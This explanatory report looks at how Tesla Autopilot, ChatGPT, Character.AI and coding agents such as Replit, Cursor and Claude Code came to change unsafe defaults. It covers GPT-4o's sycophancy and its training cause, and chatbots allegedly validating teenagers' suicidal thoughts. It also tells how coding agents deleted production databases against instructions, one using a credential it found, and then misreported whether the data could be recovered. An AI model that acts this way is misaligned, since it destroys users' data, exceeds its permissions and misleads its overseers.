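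Keeping the two roles separate has advantages. The NTSB does not assign blame or legal liability, and US law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. It can therefore list everything that contributed to an accident, including a regulator's failings, without having to prove a case against anyone. The disadvantage is that a company can ignore its recommendations. By February 2020, five of the six manufacturers had officially replied to the recommendation about sensing attention. Tesla had not, although during later investigations it had told the NTSB about its changes to the warnings.

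Three of those investigations involved crashes in 2018 and 2019. In January 2018 a Model S hit a fire engine that was blocking a freeway lane in Culver City, California. The car's driver reported no injuries.

Two months later, Autosteer steered a Model X out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and towards the end of a concrete barrier. The car accelerated and hit the barrier's crash cushion at about 71 miles an hour, and the driver died. He had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. He had received no warning in the 15 minutes before the crash, although his hands had been off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds.

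In March 2019 a Model 3 went under a trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver died in almost the same way as the man near Williston. This time the NTSB's list of contributing factors included Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot worked and NHTSA's failure to develop a method of verifying such limits.

After the Mountain View crash, Tesla again shortened the time before a driver got a warning. By early 2020, the warning came after 60 seconds at 25 miles an hour and after ten seconds, or a quarter of a mile, at 90.

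### NHTSA's analysis of 956 crashes

In August 2021 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into eleven incidents in which Teslas using Autosteer had encountered stationary emergency vehicles. These were harder to blame on other road users than the crashes with turning trucks, because a stationary vehicle cannot fail to yield. NHTSA expanded the inquiry in June 2022. By then, according to Fortune (2022), the inquiry covered 830,000 cars, and NHTSA had identified 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, which had injured 15 people and killed one.

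NHTSA's final analysis, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. For 446 crashes between January 2018 and August 2022, investigators examined evidence such as video, data recorders and vehicle logs. For another 510 in the following year, they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions, though they had video and logs for some.

They set aside 489 of the 956. In many of these the evidence was inadequate, the other driver was at fault or Autopilot had not been fully on. Another 75 involved the test version of Full Self-Driving, a more advanced Tesla system. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

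| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver apparently cancelled Autosteer by accident while cruise control stayed on | 111 |

Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA had enough data on 109 frontal crashes to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. It would have been visible for less than two seconds in only eight. In a group of 135 crashes, 82 per cent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, even though they had satisfied Tesla's attention check.

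The analysis cannot show how often cars crash on Autopilot, or whether the same people would have had fewer crashes without it. It covers only the crashes NHTSA learned about. Tesla's cars report many crashes automatically, while most of its competitors relied mainly on customers' claims, so a simple count could make Tesla look worse. NHTSA acknowledged this and looked closely at how the crashes happened. The data on visibility and braking are good evidence that many drivers had time to act but did not.

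NHTSA also compared Autopilot with similar systems and concluded that Tesla was an outlier because Autopilot was unusually permissive but had a weak attention check. When a driver made a small steering correction, the other systems tested paused and then resumed. Autosteer resisted the correction and then switched off, which could discourage drivers from helping to steer. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) calls the difference between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do a "critical safety gap".

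### The recall and the inquiry into it

NHTSA began meeting with Tesla on 16 October 2023 to discuss its tentative conclusions, and on 5 December Tesla decided to recall 2,031,220 cars. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but was recalling the cars to resolve the inquiry. Tesla did accept that Autosteer's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse in some circumstances.

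Tesla carried out the recall through a software update, which most cars received quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that Tesla had updated about 90 per cent of the recalled cars by May 2024 and almost 99 per cent by January 2026.

The update had five parts, as NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers did not realise that they had cancelled Autosteer | An option to start Autosteer and cruise control together, so that accidental steering cancels both |
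| Drivers used Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
| Drivers disengaged as soon as Autopilot was on | Closer monitoring just after they turned it on |
| Drivers disengaged repeatedly | A one-week suspension after three or five forced switch-offs, depending on whether a cabin camera was available |
| Drivers could miss the warnings | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

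Drivers could still turn on Autopilot away from highways. The first change in the table was an option that made the car slow noticeably if a driver cancelled the steering by nudging the wheel. Previously, the car could keep its speed, as apparently happened in the 111 accidental cancellations. The option was off by default in the recalled cars, so owners had to find it in a menu, and they could turn it off again even while driving.

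On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed its inquiry into Autopilot and opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) records 20 crashes in updated cars, including all three types from the earlier analysis. None caused a reported injury. In preliminary tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found that the warnings began no differently under the old and new software. Philip Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had evidently tried to do as little as possible.

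The update might have prevented other crashes, so the 20 crashes alone don't show that it failed. To judge its effect, NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven on Autopilot with and without the update. NHTSA (2024) later gave the company until 28 August to answer the remaining questions. The test with the covered camera is more informative than the crash count, since it suggests that drivers who blocked the camera, or whose cars lacked one, gained little from the changed warnings.

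### Tesla's defence

Tesla mainly argues that the driver is responsible. Before using Autosteer for the first time, drivers have to accept a notice that the feature does not make the car autonomous and that they must keep their hands on the wheel. Another reminder appears every time they turn on Autopilot. The 2017 Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about the system's limitations.

Some drivers knew the risks. Four days before he died, the Mountain View driver texted a friend that Autopilot had nearly made him hit the median again at the same junction. He kept using it there, which suggests that even a specific, personal warning may not keep a driver attentive. NHTSA responded to the argument about responsibility by saying that this sort of misuse was foreseeable, so Tesla should have designed its controls to prevent it.

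Tesla also argues that Autopilot makes driving safer. Its published figures have typically shown one crash in several million miles on Autopilot, compared with one in well under a million miles for American cars in general. These figures are hard to interpret for several reasons.

Tesla undercounts crashes because it mostly receives data on those serious enough to set off the airbags or other explosive safety devices, such as seat-belt tensioners. NHTSA found that airbags went off in only 18 per cent of police-reported crashes in 2021. If a company counted only airbag crashes for its own cars and every police-reported crash for everyone else's, its cars would look more than five times as safe even if all the cars were equally safe. Tesla also misses some severe crashes when the car has no mobile signal or the impact damages its antenna.

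Comparing Teslas driven with and without Autopilot avoids part of this problem, because Tesla counts crashes the same way for both. But people use Autopilot mainly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose there is one crash every four million miles on highways and one every million miles in cities, whether or not Autopilot is on. If owners used Autopilot only on highways and drove themselves only in cities, Autopilot would appear four times as safe even though it had prevented no crashes.

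The miles driven on Autopilot include those in which an alert driver corrected the system's mistakes. The Mountain View driver had done this at least twice near the place where he later crashed. The figures therefore measure how well the car and its driver perform together, and are weak evidence of what happens when the driver stops watching.

Autopilot may still make driving safer overall. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to report crashes and miles driven in a standard format, which would have made this easier to check. Even if Autopilot is safer on average, the better driver monitoring that the NTSB recommended could save lives. It could do harm only if it annoyed drivers so much that they stopped using a system that was protecting them.

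### The Florida verdict and the name Autopilot

On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. A Model S on Autopilot had gone through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend as they stood beside the parked vehicle. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped. The jury assigned him two-thirds of the responsibility and Tesla one-third, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, arguing that the driver alone was at fault because he had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

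California regulators objected that the name Autopilot misled customers into believing that Tesla's cars could drive themselves. Tesla replied that the state had implicitly approved the name by not objecting to it for years, according to Storyfa's *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky—and May Still Be*. In December 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's decision against the company. Tesla then stopped using the name in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars. Dropping the name may lower drivers' expectations, but it does not change where the system works or how it checks drivers' attention.

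### Why the deaths did not force an earlier change

The two defaults had different histories:

| | Weak attention check | Use on unsuitable roads |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard first documented | 1993 for automation in general; September 2017 at the latest for Autopilot | 2016 at the latest, in Tesla's manual |
| First serious harm | May 2016 at the latest | May 2016 at the latest |
| Change decided | By September 2016 for earlier warnings; 5 December 2023 for the recall | 5 December 2023, but only for stricter checks near traffic controls |
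| Change took effect | From 23 September 2016; from December 2023 for the recall | From December 2023 |

Disputes over what caused the crashes partly explain the delay. Each fatal crash that the NTSB investigated had at least one cause besides Autopilot. Truck drivers had failed to yield near Williston and in Delray Beach, and the Mountain View driver was probably playing a game. The NTSB concluded that he would most likely have survived if California had repaired the crash cushion, which another car had wrecked 11 days earlier. Tesla could therefore correctly point to someone else's mistake each time.

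In each of these crashes, the driver had stopped watching the road while Autopilot was on. Considered separately, the crashes suggest different remedies, such as more careful truck drivers, fewer phones and faster repairs. The common factor became much harder to dismiss once NHTSA had found it in large numbers of crashes, including many in which nobody else had done anything wrong.

But the NTSB had identified the problem in 2017 after investigating a single crash, so difficulty in seeing the cause cannot fully explain the delay. The NTSB had no power to order a change, and NHTSA, which did, had just found no design defect. By 2023 NHTSA was prepared to treat foreseeable misuse as evidence of a defect, even when the equipment worked as designed.

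Tesla's smaller changes may also have reduced the pressure for larger ones, much as the FAA's directive to pilots did after the first 737 MAX crash. Technical difficulty is a less convincing explanation. Older cars without a cabin camera could not easily get better monitoring, but Tesla could have shortened the intervals between warnings at any time, and its software already identified unsuitable roads. A more likely reason is commercial. Drivers liked Autopilot because it let them relax, and frequent warnings or blocking its use on ordinary roads would have made it less attractive. This is an inference from the product's appeal, as Tesla did not state such a motive in its filing.

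The Williston crash probably triggered the 2016 update, which came four months later. Pressure from NHTSA is the most likely trigger for the 2023 recall. Tesla recalled the cars after seven weeks of talks with the agency, which could have forced a recall, while rejecting the agency's analysis. No single crash explains the recall's timing, since the 13 fatal frontal crashes were spread over more than five years, but NHTSA could not have made its case without the accumulated crashes.

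## Chatbots: flattering answers and conversations with minors

Tesla agreed to its recall only after NHTSA had analysed hundreds of crashes. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and OpenAI withdrew it within five days. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with them 21 months after a 14-year-old user died.

### How user ratings can produce flattery

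In April 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o. OpenAI updated the model to improve its "default personality", but ChatGPT then praised virtually any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat (2025). Researchers call this tendency to seek approval at the expense of honesty "sycophancy". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the failed update, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

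OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how training could have caused the sycophancy. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers. The model then writes answers, several reward signals score them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

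These ratings are useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people often rate an answer as soon as they have read it, before they have acted on the advice. Suppose that someone asks about a weak business plan, and that the model could give either a frank answer or a flattering one. With invented scores out of ten, the totals might be as follows:

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
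|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8 | 5 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

The flattering answer scores higher once user ratings count for more than a third of the total. Training would then favour flattery even though nobody at the company had asked for it.

OpenAI thinks something similar happened. It believes the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company was less certain how much the ratings had contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The explanation is more plausible because Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that both people and the reward models trained on their preferences sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

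### Why testing did not stop the launch

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

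OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few testers' unease, and it chose the numbers, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The trial with users was also a poor check for flattery. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had just been used in training, and a model trained to please raters tends to get good ratings. The testers' impressions were more independent evidence.

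The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted.

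OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could block a release even if user trials looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce small updates and their known limitations. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

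These rules address the reason the launch went ahead, which was that OpenAI had received a warning but had no rule that gave it enough weight. They still depend on somebody being willing to stop a popular update because it feels wrong. The withdrawal removed only the extra flattery and returned users to an earlier GPT-4o, which later became the subject of lawsuits.

### A death in Florida and Character.AI's first safeguards

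Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its users could create chatbots and talk to them about almost anything for as long as they liked. The risk that companion chatbots pose to children was documented before the company's first known case. In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered a rival service, Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and the lack of age checks.

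Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports her claims that he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot, and that Character.AI neither alerted a parent nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Common Sense Media (2024), a child-safety organisation, reported a broader allegation that the company had knowingly designed and marketed a predatory product to children. The company said that it took safety seriously. In September 2025 a Colorado family sued over an earlier death that they blamed on the platform. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old, had died by suicide in November 2023 after talking to Character.AI chatbots.

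Character.AI announced new safeguards as Garcia's lawsuit became public. If a user mentioned suicide or self-harm, a pop-up would direct them to a crisis line, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. The company also promised to remove more inappropriate content, especially for under-18s. It had probably begun this work earlier, since few companies could build it all in a day. The lawsuit may therefore have influenced when the company announced the safeguards more than its decision to add them.

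More restrictions followed over the next few months. Futurism had found characters on the platform that discussed suicide and sexual abuse with users, and it reported that the company had promised a separate, stricter model for under-18s and a reminder after an hour of chatting. Families in Texas sued in December 2024, and within days the company had introduced the stricter model and said that parental controls were coming. Teenagers could still talk to the characters with no time limit.

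In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the Constitution protected the chatbot's words as speech. A court at this point assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and decides whether it would support a claim, so the ruling did not establish why Setzer died. It did make a trial, and a large award against the company, more likely.

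### OpenAI and the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released its flattering update. His parents sued the company on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. In November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

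On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in a public statement that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A company's admission of a weakness in its own product is stronger evidence than an allegation, but it does not establish what caused one person's death. The admission suggests that tests that use only short exchanges could miss the problem.

OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of September, but they helped only families that set them up. Once a parent and a teenager had linked their accounts, the parent could set hours of use, switch off some features and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress.

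OpenAI changed the default itself in January 2026, when it added age prediction to ChatGPT. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from information such as how long the account has existed and when the person is active. If the estimate is uncertain, the under-18 settings apply, and an adult can then prove their age. This default is fail-safe, but it wrongly restricts some adults. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a stricter version for users aged 13 to 17. Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026) mentions stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual chats. *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI would try to enrol all young users automatically.

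### What came before each change

Pressure on both companies increased quickly in the second half of 2025:

| 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Press reports reveal that Meta's internal rules allowed romantic chats with minors; Texas begins investigating Character.AI |
| 26 August | The Raine family sues OpenAI |
| 2 September | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month |
| 11 September | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, orders seven companies to provide information about companion chatbots and children |
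| 16 September | OpenAI announces its plan for age prediction; Garcia and Raine's father testify to the US Senate |
| 29 September | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 13 October | California's governor signs SB 243, a law on companion chatbots |
| 28 October | Two senators propose a federal ban on AI companions for minors |
| 29 October | Character.AI announces its ban |
| 25 November | The ban takes effect |

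The Raine lawsuit most likely prompted OpenAI's parental controls. The company promised them a week after the lawsuit and before the FTC's orders, so the orders cannot explain the decision. The orders may have influenced the announcement on age prediction five days later, but a Senate hearing on the day of the announcement explains the date equally well.

A single trigger for Character.AI's ban is harder to find. SB 243 cannot have required it. The law requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and, for users they know to be minors, to suggest a break every three hours and guard against sexually explicit material. An earlier version of the bill was tougher but would still have let teenagers keep chatting. According to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, it included regular audits and a ban on reward systems that encourage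 use, neither of which is in the final law.

Smalley, a reporter for The Record, quotes the company's explanation for the ban, which cited news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If the conversations themselves might be harmful, better filters would not be enough. The explanation does not cite the lawsuits, but that is weak evidence about their influence, because a company defending itself in court has good reason not to mention them. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the ban to both lawmakers and lawsuits, which fits the order of events better than either one alone.

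Fortune (2025) reported that under-18s could chat for up to two hours a day until the ban took effect, and that Character.AI planned to lower this limit gradually. On 25 November the company replaced the conversations with Stories, in which teenagers choose between branches of a guided plot, according to Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots*. The reversal is partial because the ban depends on identifying teenagers who claim to be adults, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported doubts about how well that would work.

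Meta soon made a similar change, saying in January 2026 that it would stop teenagers from using its AI characters until a revised version was ready, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*. Character.AI was therefore early in a wider change, and might have had to restrict its chats in 2026 even if Garcia had never sued.

### Users' attachment

Users may grow attached to a chatbot, so withdrawing it can hurt the people the change is supposed to protect. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reports that Setzer became despondent after his mother took away his phone, and that she later interpreted this as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. In the same article, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that Character.AI's ban could itself put some children at risk of self-harm, and asked the state to issue a public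 announcement. The company said it had consulted experts on teenagers' online safety and given users lists of other forums and mental health resources.

This is a good argument for tapering off access over some weeks, as Character.AI did, but a poor one for keeping the default. If a company waits, new users will go on forming attachments, and it will have more people to wean off the product later.

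OpenAI met the same obstacle with adults when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Complaints had also led Microsoft to withdraw its macro block, but OpenAI kept GPT-5 as the default, so subscribers got GPT-4o only if they chose it.

That October OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It then had roughly 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people. In November seven more lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides or delusions. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice and another round of protests. It gave low use as its reason, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o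 each day. The retirement removed a model that many families blamed for harm, but it is unclear whether OpenAI made the decision for safety reasons.

### Settlements and a bankruptcy

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and others brought by families in Colorado, Texas and New York. The settlements spared the families a trial but also meant that no jury would decide whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths.

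State governments then sued as well. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January, and Pennsylvania followed in May over a chatbot that had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Florida had sued OpenAI by June, and that courts had refused to protect chatbots under Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

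Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without its legal costs. According to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mainly because of the cost of computing power and staff.

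The bankruptcy made the safeguards' future less certain. Forty attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale, according to *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs as the buyer of its app, subject to court approval. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data and is committed to maintaining the platform's safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for legal duties in place of voluntary commitments like these. The sale strengthens that argument, because a new owner can change the company's policies but must still follow the law.

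### Why one change took days and the other about two years

| | GPT-4o's flattering update | Character.AI's open-ended chats with minors | ChatGPT's treatment of minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard first documented | 2023 at the latest for language models in general | February 2023 at the latest for companion chatbots | August 2025 at the latest |
| First serious harm | None established | November 2023, as alleged | April 2025, as alleged |
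| Change decided | 27–28 April 2025 | By 23 October 2024 for the first safeguards; by 29 October 2025 for the ban | By 2 September 2025 for parental controls; by 16 September for age prediction |
| Change took effect | 27–29 April 2025 | From October 2024; 25 November 2025 for the ban | 29 September 2025; January 2026 for age prediction |
| Trigger | Protest and OpenAI's own monitoring | Lawsuits, with pressure from regulators and the press | Lawsuit |

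One reason for the difference is that outsiders could see the flattery. Anyone could type a bad idea into ChatGPT and post a screenshot of the praise, so OpenAI had plenty of evidence within a weekend. A teenager's conversations with a chatbot are private, and in Setzer's case a lawsuit described them to the public eight months after his death. Lawsuits can therefore be a source of information as well as a financial threat.

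Neither this nor the need for age checks explains the 13 months between that lawsuit and the ban. Character.AI had treated users who said they were under 18 differently since 2024, so it could have ended their chats while it worked on finding the others. Lost revenue seems a weak explanation too. Fewer than 10 per cent of its roughly 20 million users said they were under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. PYMNTS put its revenue in July 2025 at about $30 million a year, so if those users paid in proportion to their numbers, the ban put less than $3 million a year at risk. However, some teenagers will have lied about their age, and Character.AI may have cared more about its number of users than its revenue because it was looking for investors or a buyer that August.

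A better explanation is that the two companies had to give up different things. Nobody at OpenAI had wanted the flattery, which broke the company's own rules, and the previous version was ready to use. OpenAI tried the new system prompt as a quick remedy on Sunday night and could replace it with a complete remedy the next day. For Character.AI, open-ended conversation was the product. Pop-ups, filters and a stricter model let the company respond to each complaint while keeping the conversations, and it spent about a year on such measures before concluding that they were not enough for minors.

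Two removals by OpenAI support this explanation, since both involved the same company and model. OpenAI withdrew the April update to GPT-4o within days, and few people missed it. When it tried to remove GPT-4o altogether, users had had 15 months to get used to the model, and the removal took six months and a second attempt. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI considered the April update a mistake but never described GPT-4o as a whole that way.

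## Coding agents and permission to act

A coding agent writes software by editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer, often with the programmer's own access to company systems. It can therefore do damage directly, as well as give harmful advice like a chatbot. Its developer has to decide which edits and commands go ahead when the user hasn't stated a preference.

### Asking, acting freely and automated checks

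A coding agent can ask the user for permission before each action. In theory this is a fail-safe default, because nothing happens until somebody allows it. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes it as the usual arrangement for most people. The agent can instead act without asking, which suits long jobs but leaves nobody to catch a mistake. In a third arrangement, a separate program screens each action and blocks those it classes as dangerous, so the user gets few or no permission requests.

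The weakness of asking for permission is approval fatigue. A programmer may get dozens or hundreds of requests in a day, nearly all for harmless commands. As Osmani points out, the requests feel the same whatever the command would do, and people start to approve them without reading. Drivers using Autopilot stopped paying attention in much the same way.

The systems an agent can access matter as much as the actions it is allowed to take. In two widely reported losses, the agent had access to a live database when it needed only a test copy.

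### Replit's shared database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software conference SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had ordered a freeze on changes. According to @IT's *「11回止めたのに本番DBが消えた」 AIエージェント“6つの暴走”と、人間の承認を増やしても防げない理由*, he told the agent 11 times not to change anything, but it wiped the live production database, destroying more than 1,200 records.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he did so himself. The harm was therefore limited, and heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was only a demonstration, although the data was real and he lost about 100 hours of work.

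According to heise online, Replit at the time used one database for previewing, testing and running an app, so an agent working on an unfinished version worked on the live data by default.

Lemkin posted about the loss on Friday 18 July. On Sunday Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that it "should never be possible" and that the company had already begun separating development and production databases, as SFist (2025) reports. He also announced a mode in which users could plan with the agent without putting live code at risk.

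The new default began as a beta release, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Publishing an app now normally creates a separate production database automatically. The reversal is partial because owners of apps with an older type of development database have to turn on the production database themselves, according to Replit's documentation. Replit moved development databases to its own infrastructure on 4 December 2025, so the fully automatic arrangement may date from then.

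### PocketOS and the missing 48 hours

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations. On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database. The company was using the agent in Cursor, a coding program, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

*Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some login details did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It looked for an access token (a digital key), found one in an unrelated file and used it. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the production data on the volume, along with the backups.

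The agent had instructions not to run certain irreversible commands unless the user asked. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is not reliable, but the sequence of actions supports the simpler conclusion that the instruction did not stop the agent.

Accounts conflict on whether all the data was recovered. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) describes an outage of more than 30 hours, a restoration from a three-month-old backup and remaining gaps in the data. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, states that the company recovered everything. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message of 27 April in which Crane thanks God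 that Railway has recovered the data. IANS may be describing the situation before that message.

Two of Railway's defaults made the loss possible. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API, the interface for other software, deleted volumes immediately and permanently. The token also gave access to the whole account. Narrower tokens existed, but Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to get a token produced one with more access than the work required.

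Railway extended the 48-hour delay to cover the API within days, and it also delayed the deletion of backups. It promised only to review how customers choose tokens.

Railway already knew that the API deleted volumes immediately. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a request for help on Railway's forum, describes how a customer deleted the wrong volume through the API on 13 April and lost production data. An employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the website and that the documentation warned of permanent deletion. Railway left the default unchanged. Eleven days after the customer's deletion, the same default led to the PocketOS loss, and Railway changed it that week.

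Publicity is the most likely reason for the difference, since Crane's post spread widely and the earlier request was one thread in a support forum. Blame may also have played a part, because the customer of 13 April had personally chosen the wrong volume, so the mistake looked like their own. Companies have also blamed human error when an agent was involved. Information Age reports that Amazon Web Services did so for a 13-hour outage after its agent Kiro deleted a live environment in December 2025.

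The change was easy for Railway to make, because its website already had the delay and few customers need a deletion to be instant. It works whether a person or an agent makes the mistake, and it does not depend on anybody reading a prompt.

### Cursor stops offering to ask every time

Crane also accused Cursor of advertising protections that did not work, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the loss when it reported the recovery.

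Cursor's *Run Modes* records that on 22 May 2026, four weeks after the loss, the company stopped offering new users the "Ask Every Time" setting. A week later it introduced an automated check as the recommended default. New users can still make the agent ask first by choosing to list the commands that may run without approval and leaving the list empty, but they have to know that this works.

There is little evidence that the PocketOS incident prompted the change. Cursor's announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, gives the purpose as letting agents work longer with fewer approval prompts and safer execution, and does not mention the incident.

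Cursor also moved some existing users off stricter settings. In June, Paul_Boudreaux (2026) complained in *Run mode not respected* that approving a single command had changed his general setting, because the request came with a ticked box that turned on the automated check. A Cursor employee called the box "an intentional nudge" and accepted that it was not clear enough about consent. The box was a preselected option like those Jachimowicz and colleagues reviewed, but it appeared while the user was trying to do something else.

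On 1 October Cursor added an option that makes the agent ask before it reads files outside the current project. The option is off by default. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, so such a limit might have helped if that file lay outside the project.

### The new default in Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before every file change and command. In March 2026 the company introduced "auto mode", an optional automated check. The announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still called asking each time "a safe default" and recommended using the new mode in isolated environments. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan got the option in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026).

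On 7 August Anthropic announced that the check would replace approval prompts as the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Hall (2026) confirms in *PSA* that the change took effect on 14 August. Large organisations on the Enterprise plan and customers using Claude through the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in, but Anthropic planned to switch them within about a month. On 22 October it announced that most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans would get the same default the following week. It still promised to email Enterprise administrators before their organisations switched.

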